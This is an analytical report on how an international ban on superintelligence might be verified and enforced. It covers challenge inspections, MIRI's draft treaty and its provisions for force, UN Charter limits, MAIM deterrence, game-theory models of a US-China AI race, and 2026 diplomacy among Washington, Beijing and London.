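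Governments have suspected violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention without requesting an inspection. In the convention's early years, the United States accused Iran of violating it but never requested one. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France launched airstrikes within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. A government may hesitate because a request reveals what its spies know, and because the accused state can claim innocence if inspectors find nothing.

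States have preferred less formal missions, and the OPCW has sent such missions to Syria, Britain, Ukraine and several other countries. Members can also ask the organisation's council to clarify a suspicious situation, and call for a special session if their doubts remain after 60 days. That is long enough for 1,000 H100s at full speed to complete a training run five times as large as MIRI's cap.

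The convention has achieved a great deal even though this right has never been used. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* records that the convention's 193 members include every state that had declared a stockpile, and that the last declared stocks were destroyed in 2023. Undeclared weapons are harder to find. Inspectors gained much better access to Syria after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. According to OPCW (2026), they have since received tens of thousands of documents and visited 20 locations, at least two of which Syria may have been obliged to declare.

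MIRI's draft sets a shorter deadline. It requires access within 24 hours and lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But challenge inspections need practical arrangements as well as deadlines. By May 2025, 51 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had not said where inspectors should enter their country, and 20 had given no usable answer about visas. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could also veto an inspection request.

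A fixed quota of inspections might work better. Under New START, a nuclear treaty, the United States and Russia could each make 18 short-notice inspections a year without accusing the other of anything, and together they made more than 300 before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Inspectors visited only declared bases. An AI treaty would have to let them visit some undeclared buildings too, and both powers would have to give up their veto over those visits.

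## Who would enforce the rules, and how

Inspectors can establish that somebody has broken a treaty, but they have no police or army. Who acts on their findings depends on the violator.

| Violator | Who acts | Under what law | With what tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company in a member state | Its own government | The national law that carries out the treaty | Orders to stop, seizure of chips, fines, prison |
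| A member state | The council and the other members | The treaty, and the general rules on broken treaties | Questions, inspections, sanctions, suspension of the treaty |
| A state that never joined | Individual members, or the UN Security Council | Members' trade laws, and the UN Charter | Chip cut-offs, sanctions, possibly force |

The rules would be easiest to enforce against companies. MIRI's draft requires each member to set penalties strong enough to deter forbidden research, which national courts and police would enforce. The treaty's technical body can pause an approved training run it finds alarming, and a data centre must close if nobody can verify what its chips are doing. Fines alone would be a weak deterrent. A penalty of 3% of turnover, the maximum under EU rules, would cost a company with $50 billion in sales $1.5 billion, which is less than the cost of a large data centre.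 The threat of prison would deter executives more. Scher and colleagues also suggest that states could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court tries such crimes, but neither the United States nor China has joined it.

National law won't stop a forbidden project if the government wants the company behind it to succeed. The draft treaty makes each member responsible for everything that happens in its jurisdiction, so a government that tolerates such a project is also violating the treaty.

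### From a letter to an airstrike

The draft's procedure against a member state starts with a letter, which the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to answer with an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

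These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but they leave enough time to exceed the draft's cap on a training run. In six days, five for the answer and one for admitting inspectors, 10,000 H100 chips at full speed could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the cap.

A chip cut-off is slower still, because it stops new deliveries but leaves existing chips running. It works best against a country that has not yet stockpiled chips, so it is more useful against most countries outside the treaty than against the United States or China.

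Protective Actions include cyberattacks that sabotage AI development, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft attaches these conditions:

- There must be credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules, or is about to.
- Except in an emergency, sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council must come first.
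- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical.
- The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It may not annex territory or use the action to change a regime.

Any member may act on its own judgement without getting permission first, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The United States and China could veto findings against themselves, so the review would restrain only the other members. A state that acts may also decide for itself when the threat has ended.

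Under the draft's legal presumption, even a medium-sized training run could meet the first condition if nobody had approved it. Only the requirements of necessity and proportionality would then protect the site from attack. Negotiators could reduce this danger by setting a much higher threshold for using force than for inspecting a site.

Eliezer Yudkowsky put the idea more bluntly in *TIME* in 2023, writing that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025)). Scher and colleagues concede that a treaty could leave such threats unstated, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to state them because clear threats deter better and written conditions make abuse harder. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, though a government under bombardment might well break that promise.

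### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace under Chapter VII, and a state may defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that self-defence against superintelligence may require acting first. But a training run is not an armed attack, and the people running it may not want to harm anyone. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, usually citing the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, argued that the need for such an act had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training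 run that will take five months would not meet that test, because it leaves time to deliberate. The stronger argument for acting first is that waiting would be fatal, because nobody could respond once a superintelligence existed. Accepting that argument would extend self-defence from imminent attacks to dangers that may develop later, and other governments could use the same reasoning to attack a rival's missile factory or virus laboratory.

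A treaty clause can't fully get around the UN Charter's limits on force, since Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties. A government can invite foreign troops onto its territory, but lawyers disagree about whether it can consent years in advance to an attack it later opposes. A state that never joined the treaty has not consented at all. The law on cyberattacks is less clear, but many lawyers consider a cyberattack that destroys equipment a use of force.

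The Security Council could make it lawful to enforce the rules against countries that have not signed the treaty, because its Chapter VII decisions bind every UN member. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could extend the chip rules to countries outside the treaty if the United States and China agreed on a ban and Russia, Britain and France did not use their vetoes.

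The likeliest violators could block enforcement by the Security Council, because each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, even one about its own conduct. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but that rule does not cover decisions under Chapter VII. The five can also veto action against their allies. The General Assembly can condemn a violator but cannot order sanctions, and amending the Charter to remove the veto would require the consent of all five.

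### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear technology ran into this problem in 1946. An American government report, written under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants but no special punishments. The plan relied on warning other countries early enough to act. If a country seized a plant on its territory, the others would know at once and could respond before it had built many bombs.

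Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the American plan, thought this too weak. He wanted swift and certain punishment, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would keep its own bombs until the system was working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states outlaw nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls, and that the veto stay. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

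The dispute went beyond the veto. Stalin already had a bomb project and spies inside the American one, and he had little reason to accept inspections while the United States kept its weapons. Acheson thought Baruch's clause was pointless, because punishing a great power meant war under any voting rules.

MIRI's draft treaty lets both leading powers keep a veto. This avoids the mistake of the 1946 Baruch Plan for controlling atomic energy, which would have removed the veto over punishing violators. But if either leading power broke the treaty, punishing it would be left to any member willing to act alone.

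### What bombs and sabotage have achieved

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, with mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that the raid turned a hesitant programme into a determined, secret one. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days over its obstruction of inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent, but the inspectors left before it began and stayed away for almost four years. Iraq turned out to have had no active nuclear weapons programme at the time.

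Israel had more success in 2007, when it bombed a nearly finished reactor in eastern Syria. Syria never rebuilt it. Israel did not admit the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010. According to MIRI, it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and Iran later installed thousands more. The strikes on Iran in June 2025 did much more physical damage, but inspectors lost access as a result, and a second war followed.

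The Syrian reactor was a single target that a weak country could not easily replace. A large data centre looks similar if the attackers can also cut off the supply of chips. But a strike that destroys the chips may leave the model intact, because its developers can keep copies of the partly trained weights elsewhere and resume training when they find new hardware. Partial damage would cause only a short delay. If sabotage destroyed 11% of the chips at the start of a 120-day training run, the run would take about 15 days longer.

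### Deterrence without a treaty

States might also restrain one another without signing anything. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). Under MAIM, a country that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which whoever attacks first can expect a devastating reply.

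*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning as follows. A country that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. No rival could trust its promises. Rivals also have the means to interfere, because frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, companies' security is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They could start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks and physical strikes. Knowing this, the leading country would hold back or negotiate.

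Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, splits the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability, with the United States in the lead:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70%).
2. China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down to avoid a world war (60%).

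The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. By the same estimates, there is a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but if they are right, deterrence leads to a serious confrontation in two cases for every three in which it works.

Critics object first that nobody knows where the red line is. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest fully automated AI research. MIRI replies that this is the last possible moment to react, and that companies will automate research gradually, so no single step would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how bad it would have to be,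 and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a vague threat is much easier to ignore in AI, because companies improve their models every few weeks for ordinary commercial reasons, whereas blacking out a country is a single, unmistakable act.

Rivals would also have to see what the other side was doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on each side having enough visibility as well as enough ability to sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and his co-authors would use the threat of attack to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one.

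A further objection is that losing a project to sabotage costs a country little more than giving it up voluntarily. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make this point in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND. Let *V* be the value of winning, *C* the cost of the project, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *K* any further punishment that comes with successful sabotage. Racing pays if

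(1 − *s*) × *V* > *C* + *s* × *K*.

Suppose a government values victory at $10 trillion and the project costs $500 billion. Without further punishment, sabotage deters the government only if it works at least 95% of the time. If the attackers also inflict $5 trillion of other damage, 63% is enough. Sabotage that only delays a project therefore has to come with wider attacks to deter it, and those are more likely to start a war. MIRI describes two series of war games in which American and Chinese sabotage slowed AI development, though its author had not yet seen development stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still steer a rival away from the riskiest methods, and that protecting a project against attack takes money from research. A leader who fears losing control of superintelligence would also place a lower value on victory.

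*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that someone who wants MAIM to work should therefore build data centres far from cities and leave them somewhat open to foreign hackers. That openness would also make the models easier to steal.

Nuclear deterrence is steadier because waiting is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. A nuclear first strike pays only if the value of victory exceeds

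*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − π) × *D*] ÷ π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, *D* the damage from a reply and *I* the cost of attacking. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, victory must be worth more than 910 if π is 10%, but only about 12 if π is 90%. Countries that hide their missiles in submarines keep π low. In a race to AGI, the loser has no such second strike, so a country that is falling behind has a reason to act early. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), it might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its existence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

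Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself, and that MAIM would manage them through agreed warnings and gradual steps. They are right that governments may consider sabotage whether or not anyone publishes a theory of it. But a declared policy would encourage armies to prepare attacks and could break the Charter's ban on threats.

MIRI proposes drawing the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can check whether it has been crossed. Its draft treaty does much the same, with force as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections eventually, but they expect threats to bring them about.

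### A secret project in a nuclear-armed state

Suppose the treaty has been in force for three years. An engineer who has fled one of the two council powers reports that there are 20,000 H100-equivalents under a mountain, and satellite images show new cooling equipment. The accused government says the site is a military command centre and refuses an inspection. Those chips, running at 40% of full speed, would take nearly five months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap.

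The accused can veto any official response, but the other power can still act alone.

| Option | Main cost | Would the accused believe it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a limited inspection, with a return visit | Time, and some of the accuser's own secrets | It is an offer, so nothing depends on fear |
| Publish the evidence | Intelligence sources | Yes |
| Impose sanctions and cut off chips | Trade losses on both sides, while the hidden chips keep running | Yes, both powers already restrict each other's trade |
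| Suspend the treaty and resume training | The ban itself | Probably |
| Sabotage the site secretly | Retaliation, perhaps for a delay of only weeks | Partly, since a sealed site may be out of reach |
| Bomb the site | Possibly a nuclear war | Hardly, unless the accuser plainly fears extinction |
| Do nothing | The treaty's authority, and perhaps control of superintelligence | No threat is involved |

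The threat to resume training has the strongest legal basis. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a party can suspend a treaty if another party's serious breach radically changes its own position. The threat is believable because the country making it would not want to fall behind. But a government that signed the ban because it feared superintelligence would be threatening to bring that danger closer. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may have to weigh the risk from a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

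Bombing is much harder to believe. India and Pakistan struck each other's territory for four days in May 2025 without a nuclear exchange, so limited attacks between nuclear powers are possible. No country has bombed a superpower's most secret military project. Whether a leader would do it depends on how dangerous that leader thinks superintelligence is. Suppose the evidence has a 50% chance of being right, a strike has a 60% chance of stopping the project, and the project, if real, has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people. The strike would then save

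0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 240 million

expected lives. If it carried a 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would cost 50 million. A leader who put the extinction risk below about 2% would reach the opposite conclusion. The accused would therefore believe the threat only if it believed in the accuser's fear.

By that calculation, a state should bomb a nuclear power even when the evidence is as likely to be wrong as right, which is also a reason not to rely on force. The calculation also assumes that a strike would end the project. If the accused state rebuilt at a deeper site, the attacker would have taken the same risk of war only to delay the project, and would probably have lost the treaty and its inspectors.

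A limited inspection is the best first step, and the two powers should agree on its form when they sign. The accused country could let inspectors measure the site's network links and power supply without entering the command rooms, and receive the same access to a comparable site in return. As a stronger safeguard, Scher and colleagues mention building locks into new AI chips so that the chips stop working unless several countries keep approving their use. These locks would let the accusing country disable a cluster without attacking it, but they would not work on clusters built from older or secretly made chips.

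## Whether the United States and China would agree

Every way of enforcing a ban, from limited inspections to locks on chips, requires the United States and China to accept it first. Neither government has proposed banning superintelligence or capping the training of frontier models. Whether they might do so depends partly on what each expects to gain by continuing to develop the technology. A simple game-theory model illustrates these incentives.

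### A race with two players

Two countries each decide whether to hold back from superintelligence or race to build it. The payoffs are invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 6. A race that ends safely gives the winner 10 and the loser 2. A country that races alone always wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 6 on average if the race ends safely. But any race has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe, which leaves both countries with −100.

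A country that races alone therefore expects 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*, or 10 − 110*p*. The same arithmetic gives the other expected payoffs to one of the countries:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 2 − 102*p* |
| Race | 10 − 110*p* | 6 − 106*p* |

If the other country holds back, racing pays when 10 − 110*p* is more than 6, which means

*p* < 4 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.6%.

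If one country races to build superintelligent AI, the other does better by racing too unless catastrophe is certain, because holding back would not remove the danger the first country is already creating.

Below 3.6%, each country races whatever it expects its rival to do. Both would still do better by holding back together. At a risk of 2%, for example, a race is worth about 3.9 to each of them and mutual restraint is worth 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Above 3.6%, restraint becomes the best choice if the other side also restrains itself, but racing is still the best answer to a racer. A country then has to judge how likely its rival is to comply. Holding back is the better bet if that likelihood is above

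(4 − 4*p*) ÷ 106*p*,

which is 72% when the risk of catastrophe is 5%, 34% when it is 10%, and 15% when it is 20%.

Agreement in this game depends on how dangerous each government thinks a race is and how much it trusts the other to stop. Inspections can increase trust, but they don't change either government's estimate of the danger. Both governments have to be worried, so if Washington puts the risk at 2% and Beijing at 10%, Washington races, and Beijing, expecting this, races too.

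Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In this game, that holds only above the 3.6% threshold, and only if each side expects the other to comply. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the second condition explicit. She thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that each side could be confident the other was constrained.

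A more elaborate model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) leads to a similar conclusion. It starts with a single round in which the two countries would grow most by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes growing risks to both sides, such as misaligned AI.

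### What the game leaves out

The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If the United States had an 80% chance of winning, a safe race would be worth an average of 8.4 to the United States and 3.6 to China. The United States would then prefer a race to mutual restraint at any risk below 2.2%, while China would prefer mutual restraint even if there were no risk. An earlier article in Lawfare argued that the two countries should race less if they are closely matched. The game supports this, since the 2.2% threshold falls to zero as the American lead disappears.

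That assumes restraint is worth the same to both countries. If a treaty froze the present order, restraint would be worth less to China, because China is behind. If it were worth 8 to the United States and 4 to China, the United States would keep the deal if it put the risk above 1.8%, but China would have to put the risk above 5.5%.

The payoff of 2 for losing may also be too high. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He had said much the same in September (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). When the risk is 10%, a leader who values losing at −50 rather than 2 needs to be 79% sure that the rival will comply, instead of 34% sure. So a treaty becomes harder to reach as leaders become more convinced that losing would be ruinous, even if they take the danger of AI seriously.

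Cooperation is harder with more players. If a government thinks each of five rivals is 90% likely to comply, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five comply is only 59%. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of competing companies, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which each extra competitor leads the others to spend more on speed and less on safety. Companies may race even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they raced. But unlike the game above, the model allows degrees of caution. If one company convincingly commits to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

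The hardest number to agree on is *p*. The Korea Times article cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years, while Yann LeCun is not worried at all. A government that believed Hinton would put *p* far above the threshold, while one that believed LeCun would put it below. Official advice in Britain has moved toward Hinton's view. According to The Straits Times, the country's AI Security Institute wrote in November that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

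The threshold is only as certain as the payoffs used to calculate it. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall from 3.6% to 0.4%. In the game, restraint also carries no risk, but it would if secret projects continued.

### Washington

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He has also called concerns about AI safety a "hoax". Before Xi's White House visit later that week, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* The accord Trump signed with six technology executives that month is voluntary, so it gives Beijing no assurance that American companies will hold back.

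Trump's language softened in November. On his way home from Shenzhen, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd quotes both remarks). On 20 November he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), this was a new position for him, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The day before the announcement, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had described him warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

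The two positions are compatible if the guardrails restrict certain uses of AI but not its development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to see it that way. He says that the United States "must stay ahead" because its frontier laboratories provide the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. By his reasoning, a stronger American model reduces the danger, whereas in the game above the race to build one creates it. An administration that agrees with Bessent has little reason to want a ban, whatever value it assigns to *p*.

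The US government already has some of the powers a ban would need. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes how the government uses export controls as a licensing system to decide which models the public can use. Its capacity to test those models is more limited. The federal testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

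The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and, according to Miotti, work towards an international ban. If it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Republicans lost seats in November's midterm elections, which may help. But overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so a ban would need many Republican votes while Trump is in office.

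ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti runs, has shown congressional offices in both parties its own bill, which would prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI development alone. Miotti also quotes Vice President J.D. Vance, who told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The remark shows some unease near the top of the administration, but Vance was not endorsing a bill.

### Beijing

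Xi used nearly the same phrase about AI at both autumn summits. At the White House in September, he said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for more coordination against safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control", as worded in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

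This sounds closer to a treaty than anything Trump has said, but a country can promise human control and still train models as fast as its chips allow. China also gives up little by making the promise. Because it is behind, it gains from any rule that slows the United States, and from looking responsible while Washington refuses. A better test of Beijing's intentions would be whether it let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres or accepted a limit on its own training runs.

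China appears to worry about powerful models in foreign hands, and increasingly about its own. MacCarthy reported in July that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users, after years in which Chinese companies published their weights freely. The authorities had also told Chinese users to remove Anthropic's models because they feared American surveillance. Each government suspects that the other will use AI to attack its networks, and this has led both to build controls that a treaty could use, though so far they use them to compete with each other.

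China objects to other countries making rules without it. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November, the Chinese foreign ministry opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", VOA (2026) reports. China also opposes the American chip rules of 16 November. AI is only one of the issues between the two countries. Xi used the Shenzhen talks to press Trump on Taiwan, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), and one side could easily treat an AI agreement as a concession to trade for something else.

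### What the summits produced

In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). VOA reported during the week of the Shenzhen summit that the channel was not yet working and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had planned to use the Shenzhen talks to work out how the warnings would function and how the two sides could share ways of testing advanced models.

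The most specific result was an understanding on weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first phrase is much broader. A drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but many officers would not call one strike a major action.

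VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower but clearer agreement in November 2024. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both governments said so in their official summaries.

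Both understandings concern decisions that neither country wants to hand to a machine anyway. In the game's terms, each side prefers restraint here even if the other cheats. The promises are therefore easy to make, and they are little evidence of whether either country would give up something it wants. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and an analyst at the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to act faster than its enemies. The incident channel is a more useful sign, because it would require each side to admit its own failures to the other.

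### London

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to champion an international ban. Miotti, whose organisation drafted the bill, calls it the world's first, although MeriTalk dates the Sanders–Casar bill to five days earlier. More than 70 parliamentarians from several parties have asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt Sobel's bill. The idea was already circulating in Labour in December 2025, when LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for a law against pursuing superintelligence, with the AI Security Institute as the likely regulator. Burnham has chosen a different approach, and bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support.

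He wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public must be confident that AI serves good ends and is kept from people who would misuse it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. None of the four guardrails restricts how capable a model may become, so a government could honour the compact and still build a superintelligence if it believed it could keep control.

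Burnham told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker" because it is close to the United States and also works with China. That role kept him out of the Norwegian-Finnish initiative, and former cabinet minister Darren Jones said he should have joined Britain's "natural allies". Jones thought the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because Britain's institute has special access to American models. That access is valuable, but it also gives the United States a way to pressure Britain.

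The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the Norwegian-Finnish initiative. But its leaders' declarations are only political commitments, and they need every leader's consent, including Trump's. The summit takes place on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in the year before the summit. Burnham says the world cannot wait until the summit to act.

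### What voters have been asked

In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center in early October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", as josefely (2026) reports in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*. Majorities in every political party and age group said "too fast".

None of those answers mentions a law, a treaty or China. Someone who says "too fast" might be worried about job losses or the electricity that data centres use, and might be satisfied with higher unemployment benefits or a local planning rule. KJZZ notes that midterm voters in both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres, but that is also a different question from superintelligence.

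The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll comes closer, because the 64% who agreed with its statement endorsed a conditional ban. But the institute wrote the statement and commissioned the poll, and the statement does not address whether the United States should stop if China doesn't, or whether foreign inspectors could enter American data centres.

Pollsters would have to include those terms in a question about a treaty. They might ask whether the United States should sign an agreement with China under which both countries stop training more powerful AI and inspect each other's data centres. Support could be much lower than 64%, because many people dislike China as well as fast AI development, or it could stay about the same, because the agreement would bind both countries. A senator cannot tell which from the existing polls, though they show that voting to slow AI down would probably not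 be unpopular.

### Bargaining over second place

A treaty that halted AI development today would leave the United States ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it makes China permanently second. It argues that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, in practice by restricting its supply of chips, and give up the threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries.

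In the game, the threat of throttling makes the race less attractive to China. If throttling cut China's chance of winning from 50% to 10%, China's expected payoff from a race without catastrophe would be 2.8, only slightly more than the 2 it would get by giving up and well below the 6 it would get from mutual restraint. But throttling would also raise the American payoff from such a race to 9.2, so the United States would prefer racing to a deal if the risk of catastrophe were below 2.9%. A more effective threat therefore gives the United States less reason to accept a deal. China would have to believe that the United States feared superintelligence enough to stop while it was winning.

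The United States has also already carried out part of the threat. Chinese buyers can't get Nvidia's best chips, and Bessent says they are ordering few of the H200s they are allowed to buy because they want to build their own supply. He thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Trump, by contrast, says that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." The main things the United States could still threaten to cut off are rented computing power abroad, which the November rules started to restrict, and the machines and parts that Chinese chip factories still buy from other countries.

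China can make threats of its own. It could bring back controls on rare earths, which many industries need, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Its commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the latest chip rules. The trade truce runs only until 10 January. An American threat over chips could therefore lead to a trade war instead of an AI slowdown, and Xi could hardly be seen to sign an AI treaty under open pressure.

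How much the United States needs a deal depends on the size of its lead. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The second figure is based on an estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up around half of that lead through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers.

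ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, because followers also benefit from published ideas, cheaper second-hand training data and stolen secrets. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement and still keep its lead.

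The estimate is uncertain. Public release dates understate the American lead because American companies keep their best models to themselves for months, and ChinaTalk would add about two months to account for this. American companies have also started hiding their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, China depends less on following American companies than it used to, so an American slowdown would slow China less.

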